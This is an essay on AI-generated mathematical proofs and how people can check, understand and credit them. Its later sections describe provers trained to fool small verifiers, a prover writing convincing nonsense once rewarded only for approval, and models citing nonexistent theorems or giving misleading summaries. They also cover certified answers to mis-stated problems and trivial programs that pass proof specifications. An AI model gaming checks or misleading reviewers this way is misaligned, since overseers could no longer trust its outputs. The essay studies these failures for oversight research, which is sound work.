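Tao based the essay on a lecture he gave in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He assumes that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level mathematics and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems.

Tao starts with the obvious goal of solving as many problems as possible, then adds conditions to it. The first is that somebody must verify the solutions, because people can pursue the original goal by sending out wrong proofs. Every mathematician with a public email address receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. But an AI prover could produce a long, verified proof that even the people who prompted it don't understand, so he adds that the result must be clear to other mathematicians. A clear paper still does little for its field if nobody takes it up, so he next requires the community to digest and accept the result, which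 authors can encourage but can't do themselves.

In the final version, mathematicians also absorb the result into the definitive theory of the field. They state it in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. He points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had reworked in this way.

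Mathematicians seldom had to state this explicitly, because whoever solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique that others could learn. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress. Tao expects this measure to fail because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise, and generative AI is unusually good at producing output that looks satisfactory whether or not it is. He predicts that verified proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can write readable versions, and readable papers faster than volunteers can referee them.

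His rule, meant to slow this down, is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if it has passed formal verification.

The talk is a more lenient test than it may sound. Appel and Haken could not have said why each of their 1,482 configurations was reducible, but they could explain to other experts how the proof worked, so they would have passed. Alpöge probably wouldn't have passed on the day he released the proof, since he said he had little command of some of the mathematics central to it.

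The rule would have done harm if Alpöge had taken it as a reason to keep his archive private. Rubinstein, Holtz and Liu could start writing accounts for human readers within days because the code was public. Tao probably doesn't want such secrecy, since his list of useful new projects includes Palomar, the public registry for Lean proofs. On that reading, authors can register a certified proof at once, but a journal should wait until somebody can explain it. This arrangement seems sensible, and it does little harm as long as nobody treats a registry entry as worthless.

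### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is more cautious. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it in June. Its more than 2,600 signatories say that proof gives both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true.

The declaration advises authors to disclose their tools and supply formal proofs where feasible, to help reviewers. Human authors keep sole responsibility for correctness. Mathematical societies should hold automated results to standards that "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments", and should still insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues. Press releases and blog posts can support peer review but not replace it.

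All of this is consistent with counting an unexplained formal proof as a proof, and the word "might" lets each society decide how much explanation to demand. A newsletter post, also called *The Leiden Declaration*, praises much of the document but objects that its recommendations do more for the culture of mathematics than for its values. The demand for peer review is a good test of that objection. Referees could have added little to the Lean community's checks on whether Alpöge's theorem was true, but they could still judge whether a written account of the proof explains it, which no proof assistant can do.

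### Do we know that the theorem is true?

Torres reports that on 20 November, the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. So Alpöge's proposed proof, which nobody could read, gave mathematicians a better reason to believe the theorem than Masullo's did.

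DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a formal check does not settle whether a result should count, because people must also trust the checker and all the software beneath it. They report that in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel accepted false AI-generated proofs, and that the independent checker nanoda missed the errors too. One of the proofs claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

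That is a good reason not to rely on one or two checkers. It is a weaker objection to the Riemann proof, because con-leche and con-ron also accepted it, and both come with a proof that they never accept a false statement if set theory is consistent. Masullo's draft shows that the alternative, months of reading by an expert, isn't safe either.

We can use a theorem as soon as we know it is true. Many published results assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, including one about a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. To test a number n, you do a short calculation with 2, another with 3, and so on. If n is composite, one of these calculations will eventually reveal it. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, you can stop at 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 calculations. The hypothesis has been known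 to be true since November, so we can now conclude that a number that passes them all is prime. The person running the test needs the statement of the hypothesis but not its proof.

DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that a conditional theorem was valid all along. The implication was valid, but it didn't establish that a particular number was prime. Mathematicians have also worked hard to remove such clauses. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena became famous for a reasonably fast primality test that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Their success does mean that few people were waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to recognise primes.

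Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, calls a result that nobody understands "a sealed box", because using a theorem requires knowing what its assumptions mean and what it concludes. But a person can know both without understanding a proof. For example, number theorists have long understood the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof of it.

His example of Fermat's Last Theorem is more convincing. If a machine had proved it in 1990 with an argument nobody could understand, he writes, mathematicians would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important, above all the ideas called modularity. Most of the benefit came from the proof, because very little follows from the theorem itself. Even an unexplained proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis would be worth having, however, because a great deal follows from it.

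A readable proof can still offer much more than assurance that a theorem is true. Stuff's *new age of mathematics may be dawning thanks to ai* (2026) describes an AI proof about the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. After reading it, human researchers adapted its main technique and within a week had solved another well-known problem, the sum-product conjecture. They could not have done that if they had known only that the first theorem was true.

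Mathematicians also cite many theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and *Even more on AI and math*, another newsletter post, predicts that they will extend this trust to AI proofs that nobody has time to read. If the checks are good, there is little reason to doubt that these theorems are true. But when a theorem almost fits a problem, a mathematician may need to know whether its proof still works under a weaker assumption. They can usually ask somebody about a published proof. If the theorem has only a certificate, nobody can answer without further research, though an AI system might do that research.

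### Is it a proof?

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago: a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Lean's rules are more elaborate, but the derivation in Alpöge's archive is a proof in essentially this sense, whether or not anyone understands it.

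In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) think that a genuine proof, as mathematicians use the term, must be both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is valid and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that experts can grasp, pass on to each other and connect with what they already know. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI supplied an answer to the problem but not a solution. They also deny that an intelligible argument is a genuine proof if it is logically incomplete, as the early accounts of Thurston's geometrization theorem were.

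In their later article on the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede explain why intelligibility should matter to justification as well as to teaching. A proof gives mathematicians reasons to accept a result without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle a person can check the proof alone.

If "in principle" allows unlimited time and patience, a person could check a Lean derivation by hand, so the archive passes. If it means that a mathematician could finish the checking in a working life, some accepted proofs may also fail, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to many thousands of pages across hundreds of papers. De Toffoli and Duede could reasonably answer that each part of the classification was intelligible to somebody, but a reader of the whole still has to take other people's word for most of it.

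Past usage doesn't decide between the two definitions either. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that the logical and intelligible notions of proof used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to decide what to call something that fit only one of the two notions.

DeMillo and Lipton take a stricter view than De Toffoli and Duede. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising its proof. They now say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", since it conveys only whether the theorem has been verified. They may be right, but mathematicians had wanted to know whether this particular result was true since 1859.

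As a practical test, they also propose that an AI company with an important result submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting and send somebody to explain the result, defend its definitions and take questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks. The proposal is close to Tao's rule and has the same advantage of letting the audience ask about whatever it finds puzzling.

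This is mostly a disagreement about the word "proof". Someone who calls the archive "a certificate but not a proof" and someone who calls it "a proof that nobody understands yet" can agree about every fact. The disagreement becomes practical when a journal or prize committee has a rule that uses the word.

### Results first and explanations later

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has defended computer proof for decades. He has long listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In 1993 he predicted that mathematicians would come to accept almost certain results when complete certainty cost too much. He was therefore prepared to give up certification as well as understanding.

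Prompted by the Leiden Declaration, Zeilberger (2026) hopes in *Opinion 196* that computers will abandon the "outdated Platonic-Euclidean" human way of doing mathematics. He expects mathematics to follow chess and Go. Perhaps fifty "math grandmasters" will remain professionals and compete in tournaments, and everyone else will prove theorems for fun while computers do all the non-trivial work. On this view, explaining a result to people is a pleasant hobby, and there is no reason to wait for an explanation before counting the result.

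Srivastava answers that a chess game has no content beyond itself, whereas other people use theorems. But they can often use a theorem without knowing its proof, as with the test for primes, so this doesn't show that people must understand proofs. A better reply is that somebody has to decide what is worth proving, and people who can't follow recent mathematics will choose badly, though Zeilberger would presumably let computers choose too.

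Other defenders in 2026 want to keep human understanding but don't want results to wait for it. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, admits he fears for his own job, but thinks many of his colleagues confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He sees the goal as expanding public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He would preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but he wouldn't keep problems unsolved mainly to protect a familiar way of working.

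Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. However, a mathematician who understands how Theorem A follows from the lemma can still explain most of the proof, which may not be true if the machine did everything. Idrissi doesn't skip the explanation himself. He runs promising AI arguments through two or three other models to find faults, then reads the arguments critically.

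The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman and his collaborators have a proof of well over 2,000 pages that certain black holes are stable. In *Will AI kill us all*, Klainerman (2026) writes that he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanisms. He would likewise welcome an interesting AI proof as something to digest and develop into new concepts.

He compares Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. In the 1820s Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Although Abel had settled that question, Galois still looked for an explanation. He studied the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations can be solved that way, and his theory changed algebra. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof.

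Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician, are less confident that results alone contribute much. In February, before the year's largest AI results, they argued in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. It isn't sufficient because a program can generate correct theorems that interest nobody, and because a proof should show why its theorem is true.

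To show that it isn't necessary, they point to Henri Poincaré, who founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper full of mistakes. Poincaré believed that certain algebraic measurements were enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, until he found a counterexample that led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and related conjectures has since led to four Fields Medals, one of which Perelman declined.

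This example shows that a failed proof can be very useful, but Poincaré's mistake gave nobody a reason to believe his claim. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments for that. They also concede that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can help people prove others, yet they say that a proof no mathematician can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are doing. These last two claims are hard to reconcile. If people prove new theorems because they know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, the proof that established it has contributed something, even if less than a good explanation would.

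Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, since people invent their best methods while searching for proofs. Galois's work after Abel is some evidence against this, but Galois still had a general question to answer. A mathematician who learns that an AI prover has settled every interesting question in a small field may feel differently. According to Klainerman, Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), written before that release, Duminil-Copin accepts that problems with urgent applications will benefit from AI proofs, but asks whether mathematicians should welcome their rapid spread elsewhere.

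In *The Future of Mathematics*, written in early October, Jeremy Avigad (2026) observes that solving the usual kinds of problem no longer brings understanding when AI does the work, so mathematicians need other ways to pursue it. He suggests, among other things, tackling harder problems, because the AI solutions he had seen all combined available techniques. Within seven weeks, the Riemann proof made that advice look less safe, because it also draws on existing number theory and shows that combining known techniques can be enough for the hardest problems.

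Avigad also suggests choosing more ambitious questions. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann needed to give a lecture to qualify as a university teacher. He offered Gauss three topics, and Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, and decades later Einstein relied on Riemann's geometry for general relativity. Avigad argues that no system trained on rewards for finished proofs could have recognised the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear. This advice would apply even if AI were good at proving things, but it assumes that people will understand enough recent mathematics to ask good questions, and for that they will still need explanations.

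### Who deserves credit?

The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people, and the Lean and Mathlib communities followed that custom when they congratulated Alpöge. He can fairly take credit for choosing the approach and steering Claude's search, but it would be odd to credit him with understanding he says he lacks.

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world before it awards its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. These conditions don't explicitly demand an explanation, but few journals would print 17 million lines of Lean, so somebody will probably have to write an explanation before the proof can be published.

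In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators divide the credit by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

The rule is attractive because it doesn't reward people for avoiding useful tools. But the amount to subtract grows with every new model, so a thesis could deserve much less credit when a committee reads it than when the student started it. The committee would also need to find out what the tools can do, perhaps by giving them the problem. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, asks who would do such work if journals stop distinguishing human from AI contributions, since hiring and prize committees have long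 relied on a journal's prestige.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to reward new "motivated explanations" roughly as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Such an explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?", and it can be as technical as the subject requires. Sanderson makes popular videos about mathematics and admits that his proposal could look self-serving, though he doesn't depend on academic credit.

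A proof usually begins with definitions. In a motivated explanation, a new definition appears only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and the author may start with a wrong idea and correct it. For instance, a proof that products of sums of two squares are also sums of two squares can open with "consider the numbers a + bi". An author who wanted to motivate this step might first recall that a² − b² factorises as (a − b)(a + b), try to factorise a² + b² the same way, fail, and only then introduce i, which gives (a − bi)(a + bi).

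Sanderson's best evidence that mathematicians undervalue this work is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject that Timothy Gowers edited. It took about half his working time for five years, and he said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) accepts that a certificate establishes its theorem, and proposes paying for such work directly through "comprehension residencies", posts whose holders would study, simplify and explain major machine proofs.

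If mathematicians get jobs for their explanations, Goodhart's law will apply to explanations too. AI systems can already write them, and a plausible story about how someone might have found an idea needn't be true or even helpful. Sanderson concedes, "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He suggests checking whether the reader can see where each new idea came from, but people will have to make that judgement.

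Mathematicians may be able to judge explanations fairly well if they compare explanations of the same result, as mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers did with nine elementary proofs. Prize judges could probably choose the best explanation of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis more consistently than a hiring committee could compare two candidates who had explained unrelated theorems.

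## Training and testing AI provers to write proofs people can follow

To train an AI prover to explain its proofs, developers would need a score for explanation that a program can compute repeatedly. The proof checker Lean provides such a score for correctness. Gamburd predicts that AI systems will soon write proofs too tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because the checker's verdict doesn't measure legibility and the reader's verdict "is not a reward at all". This prediction applies to training on Lean's verdict alone, but developers can choose other rewards. In 2024 a team at OpenAI rewarded a model for solutions that a much weaker model could check, and found that people could check them more easily too.

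### Provers and verifiers

Cole's multiplication shows what makes an answer checkable. Because 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, a speaker can convince an audience by writing down two factors. If it were prime, no pair of numbers would pass the same check, even if the speaker were trying to deceive the audience. Computer scientists call these two properties completeness (true claims can pass the check) and soundness (false claims can't).

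Most questions have no check as simple as multiplication. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to develop a check together. The prover argues for "yes" on a yes-or-no question, even when the correct answer is "no", and the verifier learns which arguments it can rely on. The experiments were very small.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models and grade-school arithmetic word problems. The prover now had to find the answer as well as argue for it. The verifier saw only one solution at a time, unlike in a debate between AI systems.

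### The 2024 experiment

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used only about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem. They gave half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same problem.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to score the correct ones higher. They then trained the prover against that verifier, with a prompt that assigned it a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. In both roles, the prover earned a reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers added these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the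 same trick was less likely to work again. Both models then restarted from their original state.

The size of the reward depended on the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives those attempts an average score of 1. A helpful solution that scores 3 earns +2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky solution. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, even a helpful one with the right answer, so the prover loses points for correct solutions that the verifier can't recognise as correct.

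The sneaky solutions became much harder to catch. An early one rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who want to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, and its only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

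The method worked only with verifiers of certain sizes. When the verifier was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote near-gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

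### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the different provers. Each judge had 45 seconds to mark a solution as correct or incorrect, without scratch paper or a calculator. Half of the solutions were correct. The researchers discarded the answers of four judges who did no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements.

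OpenAI's public summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the prover trained only for right answers. The paper itself plots the judges' accuracy but doesn't print the percentages. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the provers' own accuracy as 80 per cent for the one trained only for right answers and 60 per cent for the one trained with the game. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of training only for right answers, which implies that the original model scored about 40 per cent.

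| Prover | Right answers | How well people checked its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 40% | The standard for comparison |
| Trained only for right answers | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained in the game (helpful role) | 60% | About as well as before training |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Their figures are now dated, since AI systems have gone from school arithmetic to research mathematics in two years. The more lasting result is that training the prover to write solutions that a small model would accept also made them easier for people to follow, even though the researchers never trained it on human judgements of legibility.

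Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have grown tired or improved with practice.

### What the judges were measuring

Judges in this experiment checked whether a solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. They also describe their test as only one of many ways to measure legibility. The time limit makes it a rather specific measure, because a judge may fail on a long solution just by running out of time.

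A judge can find the mistake in the paint problem by dividing 1,150 by 400 again, without learning anything new about paint. The list of 16 divisions by 37 is legible in the same sense, since a judge can check each one, but it doesn't explain the result. If developers rewarded an AI prover only for legibility, training would not favor the algebraic proof over the list.

The researchers could have tested whether readers understood a solution by asking them about a variation on the problem, such as what each flatmate would pay if a gallon covered only 300 square feet. (They would need four gallons instead of three, so each would pay $100.) School problems are too easy for this to be very informative, but similar questions about a research proof would test the abilities that Avigad counts as understanding.

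Developers could turn that test into a reward by having a small model read a proof, asking it questions that the proof doesn't answer directly, and rewarding the prover according to how much reading the proof improved the small model's answers. But a prover might learn to include answers to likely questions in its proofs, and an expert would have to write good questions for each theorem. It is encouraging that Kirchner and colleagues found that ease of checking carried over from small models to people, but a proof that helps a small model understand may not help a person.

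### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to solve the problem and make the solution legible in the same text. They suggested letting one model find the solution by any means and training another to rewrite it legibly.

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver for accuracy, left it unchanged, and trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. On a set of school problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, the translator's versions 56.9 per cent, and a single prover trained in the older way 22.3 per cent. So the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, at least for these models, which were small and old even then. Kim and Lee add that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before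 writing its solution.

They did no experiment with people. Their observation that the translations became shorter and better organised is only an impression from reading samples.

The translator also had to match only the solver's final answer, so it could invent a different argument for that answer, much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code use different arguments for the same estimate. A different argument may be even better for a reader who wants to understand the theorem, if it is correct, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how the AI system reached its answer.

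### First Proof

School problems can't show whether AI systems write research proofs that experts can follow. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has tested this since February 2026 with problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In the first batch, anyone could post AI solutions, and there was no formal grading. The organisers soon found that some were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

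For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. They chose ten problems from fields such as geometry, probability and algebra, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call commercial models many times and combine the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

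Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions in June, with at least two referees for each. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection, and the first two ratings counted as passing. A gap was minor if an expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair.

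Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, points out that this total combines the results of all four systems, so it isn't a 70 per cent score for any one of them. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six.

A pass also indicated very little about the quality of the writing. The referees commented on exposition, but the organisers told them to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", "however bad the exposition or citations". The results on the seven problems therefore measure certification, and the evidence about explanation is in the referees' comments.

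A recurring complaint was that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hard ones too briefly. One solution, which passed, justified a step with the words "because (d−1)−b=d−b−1". Another, which failed, covered easy material at length and then handled the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments, which weren't enough. Other complaints concerned basic courtesy to the reader. One solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and none of the solutions to two geometrical problems included a picture.

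Two solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) were essentially flawless, but referees found that they explained little. A referee wrote that one of them followed the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A referee said the writing in the other was "pretty routine to check" but did little to organise the ideas or give insight.

Some of the writing was better. Referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem in computability theory was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human one, although it left out important citations. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to a topology problem the closest to something "an actual mathematician" might write. ProofCouncil also solved a problem about random heat flow in a new way that impressed all three referees, though they still wanted the exposition improved.

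In the third batch, in October, about 30 referees gave five systems separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). ProofCouncil, now using newer models, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

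These results show that a system can become very good at proving theorems while its explanations remain poor. They don't show whether the writing improved between June and October, because the problems and the scoring had both changed. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches for that reason.

### Persuasive writing

Experienced mathematicians often judge a proof before they check it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this a "smell test". People who lack the right intuition tend to present their proofs badly too, so a bad proof is usually easy to recognize. AI systems have learned to write text that looks like a correct proof, so good presentation is now much weaker evidence of a good argument.

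In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this problem by dropping the two roles and rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. Each time the prover found a weakness in the verifier, it began to write convincing nonsense, and the researchers stopped the round once fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. Later rounds generally took longer to reach that point, and with some of the larger verifiers the prover never reached it during the experiment. Training a model on readers' approval alone risks the same result, because human readers also have weaknesses that a model could find.

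First Proof's second batch contains two good examples in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof for the problem about random heat flow, but at the crucial step it treated a theorem that holds almost everywhere, meaning with negligible exceptions, as if it held everywhere. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the error. For a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, the same system cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper of Guth's it named as the source. The supposed theorem was practically the statement the system had to prove, so the rest was a short and easy deduction.

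In these cases the text made a faulty proof look correct, and Lean would have rejected both arguments. It is harder to detect text that makes readers wrongly think they understand a correct proof. ProofCouncil's solution to the computability problem, which passed, included a summary of its strategy. One referee called the summary "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description", although every technical detail was right. A reader who read only the summary would have learned the wrong idea. Lean can't prevent this, because a summary isn't part of the derivation.

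Referees' reports could help developers train better critics, which are programs that look for mistakes in proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the reports from the second batch to test critics. It leaves out the system with the most errors and keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The set is small, and its labels record only errors, so a critic that found all of them might still approve a correct proof with a false summary. The separate exposition scores from the third batch may therefore be more useful for training critics.

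### Proofs that are too polished

Tao worries that exposition can be too polished, even when it is accurate and fluent. The hard parts of a human-written proof usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. He calls these traces "natural friction" and says they show readers where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the whole text may remove them along with the typos, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

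Tao's evidence is mostly personal. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes he made as a frustrated young mathematician. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought and later looked forward to reading them. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and a student who gave up on Bourgain's papers would not be writing about them 35 years later.

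The referees' complaint about routine and hard steps supports part of Tao's argument. If a text spends a paragraph on a trivial identity and a sentence on the central difficulty, readers can no longer tell from the amount of detail which step is hard. But anyone would consider this bad exposition. Tao also makes the more surprising claim that a text can be clear throughout and still be worse to learn from, which First Proof didn't test.

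Training for easy checking might push a model in the direction he fears. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before training, the model multiplied 3 by 3, then 9 by 5, and stopped. After five rounds of training, it began by "calculating the age of Aliya", which the question had already stated, and gave this step the same emphasis as the two multiplications. A small verifier may benefit from having every step spelled out, but mathematicians who compared two versions of one elementary proof preferred the less detailed one. The age problem is a single example that OpenAI chose, and Kim and Lee's translations got shorter, so it shows only that the danger is plausible.

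Researchers could test Tao's claim by giving one group of mathematicians a proof with its friction left in and another group a polished version, then asking both groups to adapt the argument. If Tao is right, the group with the polished version would finish reading sooner but do worse at adapting the argument.

Tao also suggests that authors describe their false starts to help readers, and complains that readers learn little about an AI system's false starts, especially when the company keeps the model's workings secret. First Proof publishes logs from the systems it tests, which may show where a system tried a step repeatedly before it succeeded. But a step that took an AI prover fifty attempts might be obvious to a geometer, so someone who understands the proof would still have to decide which difficulties to point out.

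## When a checked answer is enough for overseeing a superhuman prover

AI provers may get better at mathematics faster than they get better at explaining it. The people who oversee them would then have to rely mostly on certificates, and whether that is enough depends on what they need to find out. An overseer who receives a result from an AI prover may want to know:

- whether the formal statement is true
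- whether it is the statement that people meant
- what else the output does or implies
- how the system will behave on its next task

A certificate settles whether the statement is true, provided that the checker is sound. By itself, it doesn't settle anything else on the list.

An output can do more than establish its statement. For example, writing 15 = 3 × 5 certifies that 15 is composite and also gives its factors. A theorem of Pierre de Fermat provides another way to certify this. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal 3 or 5.

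The difference between proving a number composite and giving its factors hardly matters for 15, but it matters for RSA encryption, which relies on large numbers whose two prime factors are secret. A remainder shows only that such a number is composite, which everyone already knew. A certificate like Cole's, which states the factors, would let any reader decrypt messages encrypted with that number. A checker accepts both, so an overseer can't tell from its verdict whether the output is safe to publish.

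A certificate also covers only the output it comes with. An AI prover that has produced a thousand certified proofs may still misread the next question. Overseers don't have to predict such errors if they check every output before anyone uses it, but then they need a correct formal statement for every task.

### Certified answers to the wrong question

Klowden and Tao describe how an AI system trying to settle Fermat's Last Theorem could return a certified proof that the theorem is false if the formal statement allowed zero, like the false Lean version in the Xena post. The proof would need only one line, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would be correct to accept it, but the system's answer about Fermat's Last Theorem would still be wrong.

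An overseer who reads this proof will notice the zero and see what went wrong, but one who sees only the verdict has to find the slip in the formal statement. The verdict is suspicious here because mathematicians have accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, but a disproof of a new conjecture might not surprise anyone.

Klowden and Tao also mention a deliberate version, in which someone subtly changes a definition in a shared library such as mathlib. New proofs about the altered object could then pass every check and still mislead anyone who assumed its name had the usual meaning.

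Programs raise the same problem. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and to prove that no number in the output is ever smaller than the one before it. The system writes a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The proof is short because an empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order.

The obvious repair, requiring the output to be as long as the input, isn't enough, and neither are the next two. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the ones above it and gives a bad program that still passes.

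| Added requirement | Bad program that passes | Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list | [] |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| All its numbers come from the input | Repeat the first number | [3, 3, 3, 3] |
| Every number in the input appears in it | Keep one copy of each number and fill the gaps with the smallest | [1, 1, 2, 3] |

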